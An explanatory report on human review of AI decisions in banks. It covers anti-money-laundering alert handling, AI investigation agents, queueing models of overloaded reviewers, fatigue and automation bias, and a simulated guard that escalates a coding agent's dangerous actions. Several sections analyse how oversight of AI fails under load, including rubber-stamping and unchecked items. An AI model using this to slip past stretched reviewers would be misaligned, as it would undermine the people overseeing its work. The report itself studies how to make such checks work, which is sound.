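# Human review of AI decisions in banking: whether it works as a control, what happens when reviewers are overloaded, and who answers for errors

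## What human review of an AI decision means in a bank

Human review means that a person checks an AI system's output, before or after it takes effect, and can change or stop it. Engineers and bankers also call this keeping a "human in the loop". Banks use AI to score loan applications, hold payments that look fraudulent, flag possible money laundering and answer customers, and they often point to human review when asked what happens if the system is wrong. Human review can range from a loan officer who reads a whole file and can refuse the loan to an analyst who spends an afternoon clicking "approve" on one drafted report after another.

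The difference matters more now that banks are adopting AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves, such as gathering records, reaching a conclusion, and preparing or taking an action.

### How banks checked work before AI

Banks have long required a second person to check certain work. In *Why Dual Approval Matters* (2024), Kayhan, a fraud-risk manager at Citi, explains to business customers that a "maker" usually creates a payment request and a "checker" approves it before the money leaves. The checker may spot a mistyped account number, a scam that fooled the maker, a thief using the maker's password, or theft by the maker. Kayhan suggests that customers without enough staff to check everything limit the checks to certain types or values of transaction. This is a sensible way to handle limited review capacity (the number of items reviewers can examine properly in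 a given time), because the customer decides openly and in advance what will go unchecked.

Supervisors expect similar checks across the whole bank. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, calls them the "four-eyes principle" in its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision*. They include separation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. The Committee also wants control staff to have enough expertise and authority to check the people who bring in business effectively. A second signature from someone who cannot understand the transaction, or cannot refuse it, would not meet that standard.

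These individual checks sit within three layers of control, which the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) calls the "three lines of defence". Business staff own the risks they take and manage them daily. Risk management and compliance staff monitor those risks independently of the business. Internal auditors test whether the arrangement works and report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors updated its own version of the model in July 2026, and its *Statements of Position* (2026) keep internal audit as the independent third line. Someone who reviews AI output may work in the business or in compliance, depending on the task. In both cases, internal audit is responsible for finding out whether that person's review catches errors.

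The OCC, which regulates US national banks, warned years ago in its *Internal Control* handbook that well-trained people with good intentions "can become distracted, careless, tired, or confused". But when the maker, who prepares the work, is a person, requests arrive at a human pace, and a bank can hire checkers roughly in proportion to makers. Software can prepare work faster than people can, so the bank can no longer base the number of checkers on the number of makers.

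### One money-laundering alert

Suppose a customer of a US bank deposits $3,000 in cash ten times in fifteen days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so smaller deposits can be a way to avoid the report. The bank's monitoring system compares transactions with rules or with the customer's usual behaviour, and raises an alert, which is a notice that a transaction or customer may involve fraud or money laundering.

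The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners share, describes what should happen next. (The FFIEC is the regulators' joint council, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law.) Staff first sort the alerts, a step that banks call triage. They close those with an obvious innocent cause and escalate the rest to an investigator or a more senior colleague. An account can look odd for many legitimate reasons, and the FFIEC's examples include a property sale, an inheritance and a gift.

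The investigator has to work out who the customer is and where the cash came from. In American Banker's *Oracle launches agentic AI for tackling financial crime*, a former bank compliance employee describes how investigators search the bank's internal systems, follow a set procedure and write a long narrative of what triggered the alert and what the evidence shows. They then recommend whether to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. One person or a committee makes the final decision to accept or reject the recommendation. If the activity continues after a report, the bank reviews it again after 90 days and may have to file another.

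The bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That period starts when the bank, having reviewed the activity, knows or has reason to suspect that it meets the legal definition of suspicious, not when the system raises the alert. The FFIEC asks only that the review be completed in "a reasonable period of time". An unopened alert therefore has no fixed filing date, and a bank short of investigators can let such alerts pile up without missing a filing deadline. To prevent this, regulators expect staffing to match the volume of transactions, and the FFIEC procedures for examiners add that a bank should not set its alert volume solely to suit its existing staff.

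FinCEN encourages but does not require banks to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. When they do, a short statement will usually be enough, according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). That statement may be the only evidence of whether the person who closed an alert really examined it.

AI agents can now do much of the work in the middle. In May 2026 the banking-software company FIS (2026) announced an agent, developed with the AI company Anthropic, that collects evidence from across a bank's systems, compares the activity with known patterns of money laundering and passes the highest-risk cases to an investigator. FIS promised to cut investigations from hours to minutes and named BMO and Amalgamated Bank among the first users. According to RegTech Analyst's *FIS and Anthropic bring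 agentic AI to AML investigations*, the agent gathers its evidence as soon as a case opens, so the investigator starts with an assembled file. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* goes further, describing agents that handle investigations from the alert to the closure of the case, with human oversight.

The investigator is still involved, but joins later and reads a file that the agent built instead of building it. If the agent missed a linked account, the file will not show the gap. If the agent wrongly ranks a case as low risk, a person may never see it unless the bank also samples the low-ranked cases.

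### Where the person sits

Banks can place a human reviewer at three points. The first is approval of each decision, where nothing happens until someone agrees to it. This can stop an error before it does harm, but a reviewer has to spend time on every item. The second is monitoring with power to intervene, where the system acts by itself while someone watches and can halt or reverse its actions. This takes far fewer people, but they have to notice the problem in time. The third is periodic review of a batch of finished decisions, such as a quarter's closed alerts. It can reveal patterns that no single file would show, for example that a system keeps clearing one type of shell company, but by then the decisions have taken effect.

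*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives a similar list: approval before action, supervision while a workflow runs, and review by exception. In review by exception, people see and decide only the cases that the system or a rule selects. It is best understood as a way to ration approval, since the other cases get no human decision.

Banks do not always make clear which of these they mean. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, an AI agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The fraud analytics team approves each rule before it goes live, which CommBank (2026) calls human-in-the-loop oversight. This is a real check, and possibly a good one, since the team can take its time testing a proposed rule. But the team is approving rules rather than individual payments, of which the bank processes more than 20 million on an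 average day. A customer who hears that a human is in the loop might reasonably think that a person reviews each decision about their payments.

Mills also describes five roles that a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. Applied to the cash deposits, they look like this:

| Role of the person | Division of work | The cash-deposit alert |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An investigator asks the system to summarise the account history |
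| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | Investigator and agent share out the searches and both add to the file |
| Consultant | The AI recommends or leads; the person decides or guides | The agent runs the investigation and asks the investigator which leads matter |
| Approver | The AI prepares actions; the person authorises them | The agent drafts a report or a closure, and the investigator signs it off |
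| Observer | The AI acts continuously within set limits; the person monitors outcomes | The agent closes alerts by itself, and a manager watches the results |

Mills describes the "consultant" role in two ways that give the human quite different amounts of control. In one passage the AI recommends and the human decides, while in another the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The confusion is general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes one scheme in which the AI is the consultant and another in which the user is.

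Mills took the roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), where the consultant is clearly the human. The agent plans and carries out the work over long periods and asks the consultant for feedback, and the consultant may be unable to take over directly. The paper's observer has even less control, and can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. Mills's observer can step in when a system moves outside its agreed limits, which is closer to what a bank would want.

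The approver role most resembles the old checker, but Feng and colleagues have doubts about it. They think it suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and they ask how designers can avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have lost interest. For high-stakes work that needs expertise, they favour the operator role, in which the person stays in charge throughout. Deciding whether to report a customer for suspected money laundering looks much more like high-stakes work. Feng and colleagues' main argument is that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, so a developer can build a very capable agent that still has to consult someone before each step. A bank that makes its investigators approvers is therefore making a design choice too.

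### Four jobs for one reviewer

"A human reviews it" can refer to four separate jobs. The first is catching errors. The second is adding information that the system lacks, as when a branch manager knows that the customer with all the cash has just started a market stall. The third is giving a decision legal status. The ten deposits become "suspicious" in the legal sense only after a review and a determination, not when the software flags them. The fourth is providing a responsible person, who has the authority to decide and whose name goes on the file.

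A review can do one of these jobs and fail at another. An investigator who signs every file unread provides a determination and a name but catches no errors. Auditors who rework a sample of closed alerts may catch many errors, although they were not responsible for any of the original decisions. A loan officer who knows the applicant may bring in a fact that the credit score missed, but may also bring in a prejudice.

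Examination practice can widen the gap between these jobs. The FFIEC tells examiners to focus on whether a bank has an effective decision-making process. If the bank followed that process, they should not criticise it for failing to file a report unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. This is fair because deciding what is suspicious takes judgement, and a reasonable decision can look wrong in hindsight. But it means a review can satisfy an examiner even if it misses money laundering.

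The jobs also require different resources. To catch errors, a reviewer needs time and access to the original records. To add information, the reviewer needs some contact with the customer or the business. Someone who is responsible for the decision needs the power to reject it. A bank that wants only a signature can provide much less, so it helps to ask which job a given review is for.

### Why checking a machine is hard

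Research on this subject repeatedly describes two human weaknesses, automation bias and review fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it. For example, an investigator who sees "low risk" at the top of a file may read everything below it as confirmation. Review fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention and accuracy during long or repetitive checking. Either can occur without the other, so even a well-rested reviewer may defer to the machine. Both reduce the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch out of all the wrong outputs they are given.

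The classic account of the underlying problem comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation then makes people worse at both. Manual skills fade and knowledge becomes harder to recall without regular use, and operators who have not been running the process lack a feel for its current state when they take over. Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Keeping a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

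A firm installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

The exact half-hour figure probably does not apply to banks, because it concerns people watching a display for rare signals, while an investigator reads separate files and can stop, go back or telephone a branch. Bainbridge's argument about skill applies more easily. She worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Today's investigators learned the work by building files themselves. Those who join after the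 agents arrive may never do so, and would then have less experience to compare the agent's file with.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The equivalent in a bank would be for investigators to work some alerts from scratch. Bainbridge also argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. This is hard to reconcile with a product whose selling point is to turn hours into minutes. Mills also warns that oversight "is not a simple safeguard", since it can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model.

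Several kinds of evidence help show how far these worries hold in banks, and each has limits. Mathematical models of a review queue show what happens when items arrive faster than people can examine them, but only under the modeller's assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can measure how many of those errors people catch, though usually in settings simpler than a bank. Lenders' data cover real decisions, but a lender rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Enforcement and court records describe failures in detail, but only at firms that somebody investigated. Surveys and supervisory findings cover current practice more broadly but in less detail. Statutes and rulings instead determine what legally counts as human review and who answers when a reviewed decision turns out to be wrong.

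## Models of a review queue: what follows when items outnumber reviewers

In this made-up example, a bank has 20 reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking an AI agent's output. Checking one item properly takes 12 minutes, so each reviewer can check 30 items a day and the team can check 600. The agent produces 2,000 items a day. It gets 1% of them wrong, or 20 a day, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

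The bank would need 67 reviewers to check every item properly. If it keeps its 20, it can let unchecked items pile up, spend less time on each item, or send fewer items to a person.

### Backlog, haste or selection

If the bank lets items pile up, the backlog grows by 1,400 a day. After 20 working days it holds 28,000 items, and a new item at the back of the queue will wait almost 47 working days. This follows from Little's law in queueing theory, by which the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of items the team finishes per day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, states that a backlog stays within limits if arrivals exceed capacity only in temporary bursts, but grows without end if they exceed it on average. Capping each reviewer's load protects the quality of the review but does not by itself shorten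 the wait.

The harm from a backlog depends on whether review comes before or after a decision takes effect. If a reviewer must approve each decision first, customers wait nine weeks for a loan or a released payment. If the agent's decisions take effect at once, the wrong ones stand for nine weeks. Regulators have penalised banks over backlogs of unreviewed alerts.

To avoid a backlog, the bank can cut the time per item to 3.6 minutes and review every item, or it can select 600 items and review them properly. The table compares these options under assumed detection rates.

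| What the reviewers check | Errors in front of them | Assumed detection rate | Errors caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 items at random, 12 minutes each | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| All 2,000 items, 3.6 minutes each | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| The 600 riskiest items, 12 minutes each | 14 | 80% | 11.2 |

The random sample is limited by its size, since even perfect reviewers could catch only the 6 errors in it. The result of the hurried check of everything depends on how far detection falls when reviewers have 70% less time per item. At a detection rate of 24% it would do no better than the random sample, and at 56% it would match the last row. The last row assumes that the ranking puts 70% of the errors in the 600 riskiest items. A random 600 would hold 30%, and the ranked 600 would need to hold only 37.5% to match the hurried check. So if these detection rates are roughly right, even a weak ranking is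 worth having.

The best option still leaves 8.8 errors a day. Reviewers approve 2.8 of them, and the other 6 are among the 1,400 items that nobody opens.

The table also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers add. Suppose they wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions they see. In the hurried check, they would reverse about 20 correct decisions a day and catch 6 errors. If they reviewed the riskiest 600 instead, they would reverse about 6 correct decisions and catch 11 errors. When errors are rare, almost everything a reviewer sees is correct, so even a low rate of wrong reversals can cancel the benefit of the review.

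### Why delay grows before the team is full

Utilisation, or load, is the work arriving divided by the work the team can do. At the fictional bank it is 333%, far above the limit of 100%. A backlog can also form below 100%, because items do not arrive evenly.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard queueing formula to work that an AI drafts and a person checks. The average wait before someone starts on an item is

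load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average handling time,

where v measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). In the simplest model items arrive at random and v equals 1. Adding the handling time itself then gives a short rule: the average time from arrival to completion is the handling time divided by (1 − load).

If each of the twenty reviewers has a private queue and spends 12 minutes per item, an item takes 24 minutes on average from arrival to completion at 50% load. At 90% load, or 27 items a day per reviewer, it takes two hours. At 99% load, or 29.7 items a day, it takes 20 working hours, which is more than three working days, so fewer than three extra items a day make the delay ten times longer.

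This happens because reviewers cannot use idle time to review items that have not yet arrived. When several items arrive together, only later spare time can clear the backlog, and at 99% load a reviewer has less than four spare minutes a day. A shared queue for all twenty reviewers would shorten the waits, since the next free person takes the next item, but delay would still climb steeply as the load neared 100%. A bank therefore needs more reviewers than the average day's volume requires.

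The other part of the formula is the variation in handling times. It leads to Bartolucci and Vivo's main result, that AI can reduce the average time people spend on a task and still make tasks wait longer. In their example, a task done by hand takes about an hour, with little variation. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes more than two hours to repair. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but the variation rises more than twelvefold. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The time saved outweighs the extra variation only when the manual team is busy more than about 76% of the time.

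For a team that is already overloaded, AI brings the queue under control only if review time plus expected repair time is less than the time needed to do the task by hand, and if enough tasks go through the AI. How fast the AI produces a draft does not matter. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the AI route seems to take less work than it does when the repairs fall on customers, auditors or a later year's staff. This applies strongly to banks, where a wrongly closed money-laundering alert may create no extra work for the review team, because the mistake, if it ever surfaces, will probably do so in an investigation years later.

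Congestion also changes how people check. In the same model, a reviewer sees a rough sign of each draft's risk and decides whether to examine it. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so each minute of checking causes more total delay when the queue is longer. The reviewer's best response is to raise the level of risk at which they examine a draft, and to spend less time on the drafts they do examine. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens. The reviewer's threshold then rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong go through unexamined.

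The modelled reviewer weighs the full cost of an escaped error against the cost of delay and still checks less, without any laziness or bias. A real reviewer whose manager counts closed items every day, and who will never hear about the errors, has reason to set the threshold even higher.

### A reviewer who tires

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer chooses to check less but doesn't get worse at checking. In other models, the reviewer's accuracy falls with each item. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses such a model to argue that sending more items to a person can make a system less safe.

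Turan wrote a set of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software, and labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules or an AI model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A guard program lets through every action below a chosen score and escalates the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

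the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can now get through in two ways. If the guard escalates too little, it lets them through itself. If it escalates too much, the reviewer is tired by the time they arrive. Turan tried every threshold and found the safest share of actions to escalate:

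| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The losses are high because Turan picked hard cases that the guard scores badly, so the pattern matters more than the levels. Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows directly from the assumed decline in reliability, which is not based on measurements of real people. Experiments would need to test whether people tire in this way.

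The result also depends on the order of work, which the paper discusses less. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, escalating more low-risk ones could not hurt, because they would come after the important reviews, and even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones among them. Escalating more does harm only when routine items use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. A bank can avoid some of this harm by sorting the queue by risk, though it cannot sort items that have not arrived yet.

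Suppose each reviewer at the fictional bank catches every error in the first 30 items, after which the detection rate declines as in Turan's curve. If the bank sends all 2,000 items to its staff, each reviewer handles 100, the average detection rate over the day is about 60%, and the team catches 12 of the 20 errors. If it sends only the riskiest 600, each reviewer handles 30, and the team catches all 14 errors in that pile. The bank therefore catches more errors by reviewing fewer items, but the advantage is small and would disappear if the riskiest 600 held only 60% of the errors.

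Turan confines the argument to subjective judgements and excludes banking fraud, where the truth eventually comes out. For fraud, Turan suggests measuring the person and the machine against the facts and using whichever predicts better. This is reasonable for a stolen card, because the cardholder complains. It works much less well for money laundering, because a bank rarely learns whether the activity behind an alert it closed was innocent. Even where the facts emerge, a bank that uses human reviewers still has to decide how many items to give them before they tire.

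Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their method decides who gets the next case based partly on how many the person has already handled in that session. Their simulated people improve during a short warm-up, then decline along an S-shaped curve and recover overnight. A hard case goes to the person early in the day but may stay with the AI later on. On four sets of images, the method was more accurate than methods that assume people never tire, but the test used simulated people who tired in the way Zhang and colleagues had assumed.

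### Choosing which items people see

The fictional bank did best when it sent people the riskiest items, so its results depend heavily on how it picks them. Researchers use the term "learning to defer" for training a system to decide when to act alone and when to hand a case to a person.

The simplest rule sends a person every item that the AI scores as more uncertain than a fixed threshold. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) show that this leaves reviewers idle on quiet days, while errors just outside the threshold go unseen, and gives them too many items on busy days. Their alternative sends an item to a person only if the expected loss from letting the system decide it alone is larger than the loss from delaying the other items. They estimate that delay from the number of similar items already waiting, so the threshold for review rises and falls with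 the queue.

In Lykouris and Weng's model, the system learns from reviewers' decisions, but only on the items they see. If a bank never reviews low-ranked alerts, its system can't learn which of them it ranked wrongly. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve some reviews for items chosen mainly for what the system can learn from them. However, they assume that a review always reveals the correct answer, so congestion in this model delays reviews without making them less accurate.

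Alves, Leitão and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai tested routing on a task closer to bank work in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). They used a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, generated from real ones. Of the artificial applications, 1.1% are fraudulent. One model raised alerts, which the researchers then divided among nine simulated analysts and a second model. Their method, DeCCaF, first estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each kind of case. It then assigns a whole batch at once, looking for the lowest total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit. Assigning in batches matters because the best analyst cannot take every case and helps most on cases where the others would do worst.

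DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In a typical setting, where a missed fraud costs about 18 times as much as a false alarm, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.4 units, against 4.0 with random assignment and 4.6 with the model deciding alone. Random assignment would therefore have given a bank about half of DeCCaF's improvement over the model alone. In one of the six settings, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

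An earlier dataset from the same group, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), gave a similar result. It simulated 50 fraud analysts with different habits and biases, and limited how many cases each could review per batch. A simple method declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until they reached their limits, and accepted the rest. With a mixed team, this beat two methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes, probably because fraud is rare and those methods had too few examples to learn which frauds each analyst misses. A real bank would have the same shortage, which is a reason to get the ranking right before trying to match cases to individual analysts.

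A bank also needs to know how many items it must send to people to reach the accuracy it wants. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, worked this out for 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to a human reviewer. They chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is

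share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To be statistically confident of reaching 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were right, against 78% for GPT-5.4. Two products with the same accuracy can therefore need very different numbers of reviewers, which a bank will miss if it compares them on accuracy alone.

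Chatrath and colleagues had no people take part, so they assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time. Under that assumption, no amount of review can raise overall accuracy above 90%, so their numbers do not carry over to a bank where errors are rare. In the fictional bank, the riskiest 600 items contain 14 errors, which means the agent is already right on almost 98% of them. Reviewers who decided each of those cases afresh and were right 90% of the time would leave 60 errors. To be useful there, a reviewer has to be right more often than the agent or override it only on strong evidence.

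### When a second check repeats the first

Banks often respond to a weak check by adding another. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed, together they miss 80% of 30%, or 24%. The second check then lowers the miss rate by 6 percentage points instead of the expected 21.

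Two reviewers miss some of the same errors because some are hard for anyone to spot, and because neither can see an account that is missing from the file they both read. Either may also check less carefully, knowing that the other has already signed off or will review the file next.

FiFAR gives a rough idea of how much less review helps when reviewers tend to make the same errors as the AI. Alves and colleagues simulated two groups of analysts with similar accuracy, a standard group and one that relied more heavily on the model's score. The total cost of errors was 918 when the model decided alone, between 731 and 742 with the standard analysts, and between 813 and 816 with those who relied more on the model. The more reliant group therefore reduced the cost by little more than half as much as the standard group. Because the researchers built the overlap in errors into the simulation, the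 result shows how much such an overlap could weaken review, but not how large it is among real staff.

A second check also uses up capacity, because the fictional bank can review only 300 items instead of 600 if two people examine each one. Even if the two checks were fully independent and together caught 96% of errors, checking the riskiest 300 items twice would catch more errors than checking 600 once only if those 300 held more than 58% of all errors.

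A second AI could check all 2,000 items, but its value depends on how many of the agent's actual errors it detects. Its accuracy on cases in general is a poor guide, because the agent's errors are the cases that are hard for this kind of system. A checker built on the same model, or given only the agent's summary, may be right on 95% of all items and still accept most of the agent's mistakes. If it chose the 600 items for people to review but detected only 20% of the errors, the reviewers would see 4 errors, fewer than the 6 expected in a random 600.

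Settling the matter would take research on how far AI checkers share the errors of the systems they check, but the closest evidence here is indirect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty information.

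The study cannot provide a detection rate for AI checkers because it covers only failed runs, which leaves out any error that another agent caught in time. An AI model also did the annotation, so the study itself relied on AI to check AI. Its practical suggestion still seems sound. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the errors. In a bank, that would mean giving the checker the transactions and account records themselves, and measuring it on errors the agent actually made.

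### The number the models take as given

Each of these results depends on an assumed detection rate. Turan's fresh reviewer is perfect, Lykouris and Weng's reviewers always see the truth, and Chatrath and colleagues' are right 90% of the time. The 80% and 30% in the fictional bank are also guesses, and changing them can change the order of the options.

Chatrath and colleagues calculated how accurate reviewers would need to be for each system to meet its target. Reviewers would need to be right 68% of the time in the arrangement with Sonnet 5 and 89% in one with GPT-5.6-Luna, barely below the assumed 90%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) does a similar test in a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, where AI flags likely payment errors for staff to correct and ordinary review covers the unflagged cases. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions reach the target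 if staff correct every real error that the AI flags, and 24 do if staff correct 60%. Flagged cases get no further review, so any error that staff fail to correct remains.

A bank cannot calculate its detection rate from its override figures alone. Suppose reviewers override 0.3% of the agent's outputs, and every override is right. The bank's records would look the same whether the agent was wrong 0.3% of the time and reviewers caught every error, or it was wrong 1% of the time and they caught 30% of the errors.

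To tell them apart, the bank has to find errors that its reviewers missed. It could recheck finished items at random, but with one error in every hundred items, it would have to recheck about 10,000 to find 100 errors. At 12 minutes each, that would take the whole team almost 17 working days. Placing known errors among the real items, called seeding, takes far less time. Reviewing 100 seeded errors takes 20 hours, and if reviewers catch 80, the true catch rate for errors of that kind probably lies between about 72% and 88%, which is precise enough to tell a working check from the hurried one in the table.

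*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends seeding errors in this way, setting a maximum load for each reviewer, tracking the age of the queue, and slowing or pausing the agents when work exceeds capacity. The fictional bank could slow its agent to 600 items a day, but it would lose most of the speed it bought the agent for.

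Seeded errors can test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that staff have thought of. A reviewer may catch every planted typing error and wrong total and still not notice that the agent never looked up a linked account.

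## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

Experimenters can measure detection rates, which had to be assumed in the queue models. They can also isolate the effect of AI advice by showing it to some people and not to others.

### Two kinds of error

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students also had an automated aid that announced problems and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but occasionally it recommended the wrong response or failed to announce a problem that the gauges showed. Students with the aid often followed its wrong recommendations, even though the reliable gauges contradicted them. They also missed more of the unannounced problems than students who had only the gauges.

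A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong prompt, and an error of omission by missing a problem because no prompt appeared. For example, an investigator makes an error of commission by closing a file that an agent wrongly marked as low risk, and an error of omission by never asking about a linked account that the agent left out. Requiring reviewers to read every recommendation does not prevent errors of omission, because in those cases there is no recommendation to read.

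### The Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment

The experiment closest to bank lending comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from retail banking and half from human resources.

First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. For the loan task, each applicant learned that a banker might lend them 100 points, which would grow to 300, and decided how much they would pay back. The average was 108 points, and some chose to pay back nothing. For the hiring task, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

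The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would repay or perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. The advice graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned €4.30 for every 100 points that one of their chosen applicants paid back.

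The advice had little effect on individual choices. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, people chose the higher-rated one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, first reported that people "largely ignored AI advice". In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Lab instead emphasized that people were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both summaries are accurate, but someone who read only the later one might wrongly conclude that professionals readily followed a biased AI.

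| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to bankers by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid if bankers had followed the AI | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by the applicants that HR staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums if HR staff had followed the AI | n/a | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better than chance without AI, and using AI did not improve their results. Following the generic AI would have earned a banker about 10 more points, or 43 cents. This estimate is probably too high, because the models were trained on the same 528 applicants they graded.

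The discriminatory advice was also the most profitable, so "wrong" here means unfair, and often unlawful, but not bad for the lender. Someone who rejected the generic AI's advice on principle and someone who was hardly paying attention would both have lost money, so they can't be distinguished by their earnings.

The AI rarely changed a choice, but its small effects were all in the same direction. Without AI, the professionals chose a woman over a comparable man about 54% of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that the generic AI replaced it with a bias against women, but in their detailed results they report this reversal only among male participants and a weaker effect among female participants. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian participants, who had shown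 no bias against Italians when they worked alone. The fair AI did not remove the German participants' bias against Italians.

The researchers also tested whether a fair AI could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. For example, someone willing to accept a slightly worse borrower to avoid lending to a woman could use the AI to see how much worse the man was. They found no sign of this, as people's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without.

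Thirteen of the professionals later gave interviews. They generally put their employer's instructions ahead of their own view of what was fair, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but their answers suggest that a reviewer might recognise a discriminatory recommendation and approve it anyway because they believe the employer wants it, in which case better detection would not help.

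### Whether people can tell when a score is wrong

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. People who saw a computer's risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also responded to the score in a biased way, which led to higher risk estimates for black defendants than for white ones.

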